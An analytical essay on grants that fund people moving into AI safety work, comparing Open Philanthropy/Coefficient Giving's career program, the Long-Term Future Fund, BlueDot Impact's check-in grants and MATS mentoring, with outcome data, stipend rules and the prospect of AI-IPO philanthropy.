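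In 2022 Zabel warned that her team could fall into "measurability bias", favoring grants that came with impressive numbers or credentials. Her examples included funding very large numbers of people and working with prestigious ones. She thought staff might drift toward such grants because other people would admire the results, and that the risk would grow as the team hired more people and she had to rely more on trust and metrics. She preferred focused help for "exceptionally promising people", so her warning was about how to recognize promise, not whether to select people for it.

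The program's rules address some of the criticism. It has been open to later-career people since late 2023. Of the nine example applicants on the current page, only one is an undergraduate and three are clearly experienced. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country and especially encourages women and people of color to apply. Bergal sent the AI Fellowship's 2021 call for applications to a mailing list for women in machine learning.

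Wider eligibility rules do not guarantee a wider range of applicants or recipients. Abungu, a lawyer who trained in Nairobi, is the clearest example of the program's international reach, but he already had a Harvard master's degree when he received his first grant. The best way to tell whether the wider scope has worked would be to compare the share of recipients over 35, or from outside North America and Europe, before and after the change.

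At Open Philanthropy, Zabel expected diminishing returns from recruiting in the English-speaking places where it was already heaviest, and hoped to spend more on reaching people elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to grants for individuals. A Stanford student interested in AI safety in 2022 could join a student group, find a professor who worked on related problems, and apply for several fellowships. An equally able student in a city with none of these had far fewer ways into the field, so a grant was more likely to determine whether they entered it.

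## Paying people to study or research without a supervisor: the dispute and the evidence

Someone far from the field's centers may gain the most from a grant, but also has the fewest people to ask for help. Funders and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### The argument on LessWrong

On LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about advanced AI post, a user called lemonhope wrote that grantmakers "should let the money flow". Lemonhope argued that thousands of talented young safety researchers had decent ideas but no way to prove it to a funder, and that they lacked only money. Lemonhope also claimed that a big nonprofit would make them ten times less productive, so funders should pay anyone with an idea and not ask questions. The exchange took place after the career program was renamed in late 2023, since an Open Philanthropy employee described the program's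 wider scope there.

lemonhope also thought that funders arrived too late. Friends who had no chance of a grant at 18 had a fair one at 25, when they were less sharp and less motivated. Other users doubted this, and one put the peak of intellectual productivity between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. lemonhope then explained that people should start learning the field as teenagers, and that a grant to an 18-year-old would probably take at least four years to pay off. Few grants in this field last that long, apart from those for degrees, so funders have hardly tested the idea in its original form.

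One commenter, who had benefited from early-career funding, replied that grantmakers had already tried this many times, especially through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), but that it had not yet produced field-changing research. The commenter called it a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and learns a little from each pull. The commenter thought the lack of a breakthrough was only a small reason to expect less from such grants, because everyone had expected a low chance of success. They favored raising the bar for early-career grants rather than ending them, and suspected that more "grifters" were applying now that word had spread.

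The commenter had no statistics, only impressions from meeting many recipients. They added that many participants in MATS, the mentoring program, had later received grants to continue their research, and that relatively little seemed to have come of these either.

Producing field-changing research is a demanding test for a grant program. If one such grant in 500 led to a breakthrough, that could easily justify the other 499, but a funder that made 300 grants would still have about a 55 percent chance of seeing no breakthrough. Whether recipients become competent researchers is a better test for a program like Open Philanthropy's, and the thread contains little evidence about it.

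Another commenter denied that funders had really tried, saying that existing grants were too short and asked for too much output. The commenter proposed giving people who explore hard problems at least two years, with more time depending on how their thinking developed. An experienced alignment researcher would judge this through a year or more of light, occasional contact ("low-bandwidth mentorship"). Established researchers might each receive five tokens, each paying for one person for two years. A good criticism of an existing idea would count as much as a new proposal, because ruling out a large area of bad ideas can be worth more than one guess at a good one. The commenter admitted knowing little about what funders did in private.

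The first commenter thought this would be a great program, but different from the grants funders had tried. The remaining disagreement was about what newcomers should do with their freedom. The first commenter had spent too long searching for novel ideas without understanding why the problem was hard, and expected others to waste effort the same way. The token scheme also differs from lemonhope's proposal, since someone qualified would choose the recipients and monitor them. The more recent post *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* is closer to lemonhope's view. It argues that ordinary grants reach only people who already think of themselves as researchers, can write a proposal and look fundable.

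### Mentors, feedback and models

In a separate LessWrong discussion about what AI safety teams needed, someone proposed paying smart, motivated young people for three years without a plan and with little evaluation. A regrantor on Manifund, a platform that gives selected people a budget to distribute as they see fit, was not sure that stipends of one to three years would be the right choice, even with far more money to give out, if recipients lacked adequate mentors, useful feedback, support and, if their work required it, access to the most advanced models.

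The regrantor was probably Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and has a Manifund budget. In a comment on the EA Forum, Kidd explained why MATS exists in similar terms: training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, mentors are scarce, and much of the necessary knowledge passes from person to person because nobody writes it down. MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants at the time. Kidd thought that many of those it rejected were very capable but had no better option than MATS, and that independent research was a worse one. Kidd has an interest in this conclusion as someone who runs a mentoring program, but also sees what becomes of many applicants.

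The regrantor suggested a doctorate as a compromise, because it gives a young person years of funding and some mentorship. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes this case. Adam Gleave, who held one of Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowships, argues that a student with a hands-off adviser can study almost anything for three to five years, enough time for two or more risky projects. Advisers also benefit when their students do well.

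The proposer of the three-year stipends objected that a student would have to ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their adviser, to do truly exploratory work. The proposer knew about a dozen professors on a Future of Life Institute list of possible supervisors and expected only one or two to support such work. Supervision can therefore steer a researcher away from unusual ideas as well as bad ones. This is a reasonable argument for letting a few exceptional people work unsupervised, but it applies much less to someone new to machine learning, who needs to learn what others already know.

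### Six months alone

In Coefficient Giving's upskilling example, a physicist spends six months studying alone, and most of the risks of unsupervised work would appear during that time.

The first comes with the choice of project. Suppose that in week five the physicist picks a method that two other groups have tried and quietly abandoned. A supervisor would probably mention this in the first conversation, but a physicist working alone may not find out until month four, after spending half the grant on it. An experienced AI governance researcher advises newcomers to assume that at least four in five of their early project ideas are bad, and warns that a bad idea can look good to its author for years. If that is right, thinking carefully beforehand is a poor substitute for criticism from someone else.

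Working alone makes a bad choice harder to correct. Colleagues notice when someone has been stuck for a week and offer help. A person working at home can lose a few days, feel guilty, and become less willing to show anyone the work. A manager of the LTFF once said independent research was "a pretty big trap" for some people that could waste their abilities and give them a bad time, although the fund had supported more independent researchers than almost any other funder.

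A critic replied that graduate school had the same faults, citing research on students' mental health. The critic added that it lasted five to ten times as long. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but did not think the risk grew in proportion to the time, because many students who are unsuited to a PhD quit. The critic suggested telling recipients that they could stop at any point and return the remaining money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times.

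By month four the physicist has to start looking for work, with some code and perhaps a blog post to show. Working alone for six months gives the physicist no colleagues who can vouch for them, which is what the employers MATS interviewed cared about most. Not having such colleagues can also hurt the next grant application. In a comment on Bergal (2023), *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager of the fund wrote that busy managers relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money.

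Grant income stops on a fixed date, whether or not the recipient has found a job. Applying early reduces the gap but takes time from study. Applying for another grant is also uncertain, as it was for LTFF applicants in 2023. The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but its mean over its whole history was 54, because a few applicants waited a very long time. At the end of 2022, it raised its funding bar to a level that would have excluded 28 percent of its earlier grants that year. Then, short of money, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that cleared the new bar. One person who applied at the end of April wrote twice in four months and got no answer. Someone relying on a renewal could easily have run out of rent money during such a wait.

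Freedom from supervision may also attract the wrong applicants. An engineer who wants to work on AI safety gives up a salary to take a grant, while someone who mainly wants six paid months without a boss may give up very little. Bergal raised a related worry in *December 2021*, a report on the LTFF's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. She wrote that funding undergraduate study was unusually likely to attract applicants who pretended to care about the cause.

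Lastly, the funder may be unable to tell slow progress from none. In month three, a physicist stuck on a hard problem and one who has stopped trying can both plausibly report that they are still reading and have no results. A weekly conversation would quickly show the difference. A funder that asks for early results instead will push people toward easy projects, which defeats the purpose of an exploratory grant.

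The LTFF would have had little time for such conversations. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. If all nine managers listed in 2023 had worked five hours every week of the year and spent all of that time on applications, they would have had about 2.7 hours for each one and none for the people they had already funded. The fund also referred a $60,000 grant for independent study and special projects to a private donor, because a charity sometimes finds it hard to prove that independent study benefits the public.

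### One grant, usually for less than a year

A commenter in lemonhope's thread advised readers not to rely on Open Philanthropy's money to make a large career change. The commenter warned against quitting a job for one year of funding, since changing careers usually takes longer and a second year of funding might never come. The commenter also advised them to discount informal promises of future support, and to negotiate for two or three years of funding or find a second funder in case the first stops paying.

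A member of Open Philanthropy's capacity building team replied that career grants are one-off by default, and had the impression that most recipients understood this and did not reapply. When the program pays for independent research, staff sometimes explicitly warn recipients that they are unlikely to renew the grant. Most grants last less than a year, with doctorates the main exception. The team member guessed that most recipients find paid positions in under a year.

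The person who made that guess was well placed to do so but gave no figure. A "paid position" also need not be in AI safety, so an engineer who returned to a payments company after six months of study would count. The low number of repeat applications is also weak evidence, because people who expect a refusal have little reason to reapply, however their first grant went.

The critic accepted that many of the grants could be short, but said that few organizations had the money to hire people for good work, though this might change within a year or two. It has at least partly changed, since Open Philanthropy's AI budget has grown quickly. The critic also feared that continued support would depend on a recipient fitting the political priorities or public image of Open Philanthropy and its donors. This was partly speculation, and the critic had a connection to Lightcone, which by the critic's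 account could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. A one-off grant has no renewal to withhold, but the worry would still apply to a recipient who later wanted a job at an organization that depended on the same funder.

The practical advice is sound even without the political argument. Suppose a recipient needs $5,000 a month to live on, has a six-month grant, and takes 12 months to find a job. The grant covers half of the $60,000 they need, and the other $30,000 must come from savings or other income. That help is valuable, but a person with no savings still cannot safely make the move. Unless a job comes quickly, Open Philanthropy's short grants therefore work best for people who could have paid for part of the change themselves.

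The LTFF handled the end of a grant differently. One of its guest managers said the fund usually gave people about six months to try alignment research, then more support if they seemed to be doing well. In 2021, the fund gave an anonymous applicant $14,125 for three months' work on a tool for understanding neural networks, and the manager considered the grant worth renewing if the results showed promise. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in both 2020 and 2021, and $31,500 in 2022, for alignment research. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for another year. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated that grant, disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but thought the work was good and had changed his mind on some points.

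Renewal gives the funder a reason to look at what the first grant produced. It also keeps some people on short grants for years, without the benefits or security of employment. Open Philanthropy's rule avoids that and makes the limits clear from the start, but it removes a natural occasion to check how the recipient did.

### Seventy percent of industry pay

*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) explains how the fund set its stipends. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same place and compared 70 percent of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the request. It was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund wanted people to be able to move into useful work without a huge sacrifice, while saving money and discouraging "grifters".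 Habryka mentioned people who might apply because they expected to be supervised less and to get by without much visible progress.

Habryka thought that self-employed people should earn 20 to 40 percent more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that standard, someone who could earn $100,000 as an employee would need $120,000 to $140,000 when self-employed, so a flat $70,000 would be 50 to 58 percent of the pay needed to match the job, rather than 70 percent.

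The rule screens applicants unevenly. The guest manager wrote that the fund probably would not pay 70 percent to someone who could earn $300,000 in industry, and might pay 100 percent or more to someone who could earn $50,000. This makes sense if the aim is to cover people's needs, but it means that experienced engineers give up the most pay and people with modest prospects give up almost none. The rule discourages people from applying only to the extent that they could really get the job the manager assumes they could.

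The stipends varied widely. The 2023 list includes $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research by someone planning a group in Buenos Aires, $65,000 for six months of working through a set curriculum and a project, and $96,000 for a year of building skills in technical alignment.

### What happened to the fund's recipients

In the comments on the 2023 report, a reader asked what share of upskilling grant recipients were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public figure, but a representative replied that light internal checks suggested the grants often helped people progress faster, and that recipients often moved into impactful work soon afterwards. The fund planned evaluations, preferably with outsiders to reduce bias. Another reader, who knew other grantmakers, said the success rate would affect how often they recommended this route.

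When EA Funds announced in 2026 that the LTFF was closing, it counted more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, and called the fund highly impactful. The announcement does not include the share of recipients who found work in the field. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still accepts individual applicants but puts more weight on founders, because EA Funds believes the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and far fewer ways to start organizations. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest, and it has promised quarterly reports that assess impact.

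Two informal checks provide numbers. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the awards. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient, with a few follow-ups.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
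| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summarized this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which seemed disappointing at first but perhaps right for a fund that took risks. However, the first two rows contain 48 percent of the grants and about 40 percent of the money. The rate also depends heavily on the six grants with little information, and would be 74 percent if all of them had succeeded. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but after following up found that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

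Some of these grants funded videos about AI alignment or a community center in Moscow rather than careers, so the rate is a weak guide to upskilling. More relevantly, Sempere also found that recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This suggests a model in which people start unpaid, show that they can do the work, and then receive money. That model would exclude people who cannot afford to start unpaid, which is the problem that career grants are supposed to solve.

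The second check is more encouraging. An EA Forum commenter looked up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF and found at least 14 doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risk. The commenter spent less than 20 minutes on the search and could not tell what the other four were doing. If the 18 were a random sample, the true share of recipients doing such work would probably lie between 55 and 91 percent, but the commenter did not explain how they were chosen. Someone replied that a good result was to be expected because LTFF recipients were the most persistent and accomplished applicants.

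The two checks differ partly because Sempere asked whether the grant had achieved its purpose, while the commenter asked where the person had ended up. A recipient can abandon a project and still get a good job in the field, as Bryce Cai did with Open Philanthropy's grant. For career grants, the person's later work is the better measure. Neither check estimates how many recipients would have ended up where they did without the money, or separates people who worked alone from those with a host or mentor.

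### Mentored programs and chosen successes

Unsupervised grants can be compared with mentored programs such as MATS, which the LTFF also funded. The LTFF's $316,000 grant of June 2022 supported an eight-week program with seven mentors. Caleb Parikh of the LTFF wrote in 2023 that the vast majority of participants reported a positive experience, and he thought the program had substantially increased the number of mentoring places. He considered it a weakness that many MATS participants went on to LTFF grants for independent projects, whereas an internship at an organization leads naturally to a managed job there. Participants who started with a mentor could therefore still end up working unsupervised.

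Comparing the later careers of MATS participants with those of solo grant recipients would be misleading because the two groups differ before they start. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's. People selected this way would do better than average under almost any arrangement. A fairer test would compare applicants MATS narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected who then studied on a grant. Together, MATS and the funders have the records to do this, but they do not appear to have published such a comparison.

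Some people take both routes in turn. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes how a software engineer with little machine learning experience studied alone on an LTFF grant and then won a place at MATS. Studying alone served as preparation for supervised work, which is probably the most sensible use for it. But people whose grants led nowhere are less likely to write about the experience.

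The same problem affects the four recipients on Coefficient Giving's program page. Suppose the program had made 150 grants. The funder could fill the page with four good careers whether 120 recipients had found work in the field or only 15 had. The page therefore shows that success is possible but gives almost no evidence of how common it is. It is especially weak evidence for studying alone, because all four recipients had a university, a research group or an internship for at least part of the time.

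### An illustration: supervision that costs 30 percent more

The figures in this example are invented, except for the two success rates, which come from the checks above. A funder spends $5 million on 100 grants of $50,000 to people who study alone for six months. Forty recipients find work in AI safety, the top of Sempere's range, so each success costs $125,000.

Now suppose that supervision adds 30 percent, or $15,000, to each grant. The same $5 million pays for about 77 people at $65,000 each. To produce 40 successes, 52 percent of them must find work. In general, with the cost per success held equal:

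success rate needed with supervision = 1.3 × success rate without it

| Success rate alone | Successes from $5 million | Rate needed with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 26% |
| 30% | 30 | 39% |
| 40% | 40 | 52% |
| 60% | 60 | 78% |
| 78% | 78 | 101%, which is impossible |

The last row uses the EA Forum figure of 14 out of 18. If that were the true rate for people working alone, supervision at this price could not get enough additional people into jobs to justify its cost, though it might still make them better researchers. At Sempere's rates, supervision would need to raise the rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, which seems achievable if bad project choices and weak references cause many of the failures. The value of supervision therefore depends heavily on the success rate of people working alone, which nobody has measured properly.

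Some recipients would have found work without a grant, and counting them as successes makes supervision look harder to justify. Suppose this is true of 20 of the 40. The unsupervised grants then caused only 20 careers. To cause as many among 77 people, supervision must raise the success rate by 26 points, from the 20 percent who would succeed anyway to 46 percent. That is only 6 points above the rate for people studying alone.

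The recipients' time also counts in favor of supervision. When the two schemes break even at 40 successes, the funder pays the same per success, but 60 people in the unsupervised group have spent six months without getting into the field, compared with 37 in the supervised group.

$15,000 would pay for nearly six hours of mentoring a week over 26 weeks at $100 an hour, or one hour a week at about $577. One hour a week at $100 would add only $2,600, or about 5 percent, to the cost, and would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 40 to a little over 42 percent. This assumes that a good mentor is available at that price. Experienced safety researchers who mentor have less time for research that the same funder probably values highly, and money alone does not quickly produce more such researchers. A less senior mentor could still notice that someone was stuck, but might not notice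 that the project was hopeless.

A funder could test whether supervision helps by offering it to a random half of its recipients, but a small program would be unlikely to get a clear answer. Distinguishing a success rate of 52 percent from one of 40 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, would take about 270 people in each group. Open Philanthropy's running total of $7.5 million up to June 2025 would have paid for about 150 grants of $50,000.

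## 2025 to 2026: joint review with BlueDot Impact and grants with regular check-ins

BlueDot Impact's career grants already include light supervision. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications to its own career program jointly with BlueDot. According to a notice on its program page, the joint review would last for "the next several weeks", and Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions.

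Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the joint review and did not describe BlueDot's part in it. The most likely reason is a lack of staff. The recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At about $63,000 each, the average for BlueDot's career grants, that would take roughly 475 grants to individuals. A few large grants to organizations would move the same sum, so a short-staffed funder has good reason to share the work of reviewing individuals.

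The "several weeks" that began in May would have ended in the summer. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced an end to the arrangement, an extension, or any results. In May, the career program itself was accepting applications "until further notice". After 18 September, an update from Coefficient Giving on the EA Forum still pointed readers to "a variety of other funding opportunities" besides its main call for proposals. The program is therefore probably still open, but it is worth confirming this before resigning from a job because of it.

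### How BlueDot's grants work

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. More than 10,000 people have since taken its free online courses, including the one that persuaded Alexandra Souly to leave Microsoft. BlueDot had 20 staff in 2026 and planned to grow to 50 within a year. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants, of which 84 career transition grants made up $5.3 million by November 2026.

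The career grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 and support people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact handles smaller requests through its Rapid Grants and sends people who want to start an organization to its Seed Grants. Recipients must work on the transition full-time and may not hold another job, even part-time.

The application takes about 45 minutes. Applicants describe what they have done recently, link to their best work, set milestones, give a budget, and explain how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. BlueDot may contact a reference or an outside expert, and it interviews selected applicants. It aims to decide in about two weeks, compared with six weeks for Coefficient Giving's program.

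Once the grant starts, recipients send a short update every week on what they produced, what evidence they gathered, how their thinking changed, and what they have to decide next. They also talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. At the end they write a short report, and BlueDot may later ask for a follow-up to improve its funding decisions. Recipients who find a full-time job return any unspent money.

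BlueDot has not published how long its grants last. The average award would last about a year at $5,000 a month or about six months at $10,000 a month, so it is unclear whether BlueDot funds people for longer than Coefficient Giving does or pays them more per month.

BlueDot Impact previously limited the grants to people in its network, such as course participants and facilitators, and asked for a one- or two-page proposal. It encouraged applicants to talk to people in the field, try short projects and apply for jobs rather than spend "six months alone with a laptop." Structured check-ins took place every three months. BlueDot has since opened the grants to people outside its network, but it now wants "concrete recent action" from applicants and puts more weight on producing research or other substantial work. Exploring the field used to be a main purpose of the grants, whereas applicants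 now need a serious hypothesis about where to contribute and a way to test it.

### One funder behind both routes

In 2025 the funder committed $25.6 million to BlueDot over three years, much more than it had given before. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) lists a grant of about $4.98 million over two years, following an earlier one in July 2023. BlueDot, which also has other donors, reports that it has raised $71 million in total, so the 2025 grant accounts for about 36 percent.

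The arrangement lets Coefficient Giving support two grant designs at once, and each organization can send applicants to the other. For example, a physicist who wants a doctorate is a better fit for Coefficient Giving, while an engineer who wants weekly contact may do better at BlueDot. If the same people assessed applicants for both programs and later tracked their outcomes, they could also make a comparison the field lacks, between recipients of similar promise who did and did not have check-ins. Neither organization has said it plans to do this.

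The usual advice to find a second source of money protects applicants less when the first source funds the second. Applicants' options also narrowed in 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed and its successor began to favor founders. Because the two programs share reviewers, an assessor who misjudges an unusual applicant could now influence both decisions.

The funder's test of whether its money makes a difference also becomes harder to interpret. An offer from BlueDot would presumably count as equivalent support, so an applicant who received one could be denied the career grant. This prevents anyone from being paid twice for the same six months, but some of the money that makes the career grant unnecessary may come from Coefficient Giving itself.

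### Three designs compared

The Century Fellowship gave people the most freedom of the three programs, and BlueDot asks them to account for their time most often.

| | Career development and transition funding | Century Fellowship (closed 2023) | BlueDot career transition grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | usually under a year, longer for doctorates | two years, renewable for two more | agreed case by case |
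| Size | no published limits | at least $100,000 a year, plus benefits | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Evidence asked for | proposal, personal statement, budget, CV, transcripts | background, references, a sketch of ideas | recent work, samples, milestones, budget |
| Supervision | none, but recipients report other income and changes in enrollment | none, but fellows could get introductions and office space | weekly updates, regular check-ins, final report |
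| Degrees | master's, doctorates, law and policy degrees | no tuition | generally not |
| Countries | any | no visa sponsorship | all but 23 |

The weekly updates address a common complaint about unsupervised grants, that nobody notices when a recipient is stuck. Someone who has lost two weeks to a broken experiment has to write something on Friday, and the contact at BlueDot can ask about it. The updates also help the funder distinguish slow progress from none. Since BlueDot asks what recipients learned as well as what they produced, a recipient can still write a good report about a failed experiment. The approach still favors work that produces something to describe each week, and someone working on a difficult theoretical question may have little to write for months.

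The check-ins are probably cheap. If the contact spends ten minutes on each weekly update and an hour a month on a call, a six-month grant takes a little over ten hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $1,000, or less than 2 percent of the average award. These times are guesses, but even triple the time would cost far less than the 30 percent in the earlier illustration.

The check-ins cost little partly because BlueDot's contact is not a research supervisor and may not recognize a hopeless project. BlueDot offers introductions to people with relevant expertise only "where useful and where we can help". Employers interviewed by the mentoring program MATS cared most that a reference had worked alongside the candidate, which the contact does not do. BlueDot's help is therefore more likely to fix drifting and isolation than a badly chosen project.

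BlueDot has also advertised for a program lead to run the scheme, in a vacancy listed on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. The lead's duties would include connecting recipients with mentors and designing support that can grow with the number of recipients. If BlueDot can find enough mentors, the scheme could come much closer to real supervision.

The requirement for recent evidence screens out people who mainly want paid time off, but it also favors people who can afford to start unpaid, as does the model Sempere's review suggested. A parent with a full-time job and no free evenings may have nothing relevant to submit. BlueDot softens the rule by accepting strong work from other fields, and a Rapid Grant of a few thousand dollars could pay for a first project. The full-time requirement is stricter, because it excludes anyone who has to keep a part-time job for the income or health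 insurance.

BlueDot also cannot send money to 23 countries. Most are under sanctions, at war or very poor, but the list includes India and China, which have more than a third of the world's people. BlueDot does not explain why each country is listed, and some of the reasons may be outside its control. The restriction depends on where the money is sent, so an Indian researcher living in London could presumably still apply. Someone in Bangalore can apply only to Coefficient Giving's program. In 2022 the Century Fellowship supported Ashley Lin's work on finding talented young people in India and China. For critics who want the grants to reach beyond a few rich countries, the newer scheme is therefore worse in this respect, although it accepts applicants from Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines.

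Of the grants to people Coefficient Giving features as successes, only Bryce Cai's and Cecil Abungu's first, for a year of research at two institutions, fit BlueDot's terms fairly well. BlueDot would generally have refused Souly's master's degree and Abungu's doctorate, and Robi Rahman's four months of part-time study would have failed its full-time requirement. Coefficient Giving chose these examples, and BlueDot may produce equally good ones, so the mismatch doesn't show that BlueDot's rules are wrong. But if Coefficient Giving ever replaced its own program with BlueDot's, it would stop funding much of what it now presents as its best work.

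### The argument over degrees

BlueDot says it generally doesn't fund master's degrees or PhDs because, for most people, a degree "isn't the most direct route" to useful work in AI safety or biosecurity. It invites applicants to argue for an exception. Coefficient Giving's program still lists graduate study first among the activities it supports.

BlueDot says it objects to degrees because they are indirect, and it does not mention how soon powerful AI will arrive. Even if AI developed slowly, a two-year degree could be a detour for an engineer who can already build safety tests. If AI develops quickly, the objection also applies to people who would learn a lot from a degree, since they might finish too late to use it.

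In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research stated that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that nobody knew how long the current trend would last. By 2026, the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving had written that transformative AI "may arrive soon" and that the organization had changed how it worked to act faster. Neither document discusses degrees, but the career program kept paying for them, so Coefficient Giving evidently did not think that fast AI progress ruled them out.

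A student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish a one-year master's in 2028, an American law degree in 2030 and a five-year doctorate in 2032. If demand for junior technical work falls between late 2027 and late 2030, as the people MATS interviewed expected, the master's student might still find a junior job, but the doctoral student would graduate too late for one.

However, a new PhD is not quite a junior researcher, and the same interviewees reported a shortage of people who could lead and supervise. Doctoral students also do research during the degree, which is part of Gleave and colleagues' case for getting a PhD. If a student starts useful safety research in the second year, the graduation date matters much less.

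One commenter on the EA Forum countered that undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students if the aim was to find people who could make big contributions within two years, because people with little experience in AI safety had often done some of the best work. This supports hiring undergraduates directly, but nobody in that exchange compared the later careers of people who did a PhD with those of people who did not.

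A doctorate is no longer usually required to enter the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded fellowships, residencies and courses for people outside the usual academic and laboratory pipelines. Most state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. But many run only once or twice a year with short application windows, and the best known are very selective. A degree takes longer, but it gives a student who misses a window somewhere to work in the meantime.

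The two sides also differ on cost. The Open Phil AI Fellowship cost about $220,000 per fellow on average, three and a half times BlueDot's average career grant. For someone who mainly needs to prove their ability to an employer, three or four shorter grants look like the better use of money. Independent work can't replace the law degree a government lawyer needs, however. BlueDot's rule is a sensible default for software engineers but less so for people going into policy. Coefficient Giving's willingness to consider both is an advantage as long as the two programs remain separate.

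### Money from AI company shareholders

Much more money may soon be available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. At the listing valuation, the 5 percent pledge is worth $75 billion.

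Before the listing, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modeled projection and that nobody has committed the money. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* puts possible donations in 2027 at more than $37 billion. Both figures cover every cause, and AI safety would receive only part. But 0.1% of $40 billion is $40 million, well over twice what Open Philanthropy probably committed to individuals' careers between 2022 and the middle of 2025.

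Money would then hardly limit career grants. Coefficient Giving is hiring grantmakers because someone still has to read the applications and find mentors. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its capacity building team, argues that some people in technical or policy jobs at AI safety organizations might do more good by helping to bring others into the field. A few experienced researchers who moved into mentoring might help career grants more than another $10 million would.

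Funders seem more interested in new organizations than in individuals. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and its *Project Tailwind* describes the targets as "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". New organizations could help career changers by hiring them, since a job with a manager solves most of the problems of a solo grant. They would help beginners less if they hired only experienced staff.

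Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for new funds aims to create a network of regrantors, organizations that pass on a larger donor's money, before billions of dollars arrive. The request covers global health rather than AI safety, but BlueDot's career grants work in much the same way. If Coefficient Giving extends this model to AI safety, more people may get grants through intermediaries like BlueDot, with weekly updates and lists of excluded countries, and fewer directly from Coefficient Giving.

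Individuals probably cannot bypass the funds by writing to the new donors. Staff at AI companies have reported receiving up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* advises people who don't work at a fund to apply for funding instead of joining the people pitching Anthropic donors. This is sound advice for someone who wants $40,000 to retrain, because a wealthy engineer is unlikely to have time to assess a stranger's study plan.

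The new wealth could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft cited Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing funders are heavily exposed too. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, was among Anthropic's earliest investors. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that his stake is worth billions and that he worries AI is advancing too quickly for society to control.

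A crash would therefore hurt old and new donors together. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding is less valuable if AI progress stalls. That may be true for the field, but it would not help someone who has just left a job. After FTX collapsed in 2022, Open Philanthropy kept its promises to existing grantees and stopped evaluating most new applications. In a similar crash, people already on a grant would probably still be paid, and those who had quit their jobs expecting one would be worst off.
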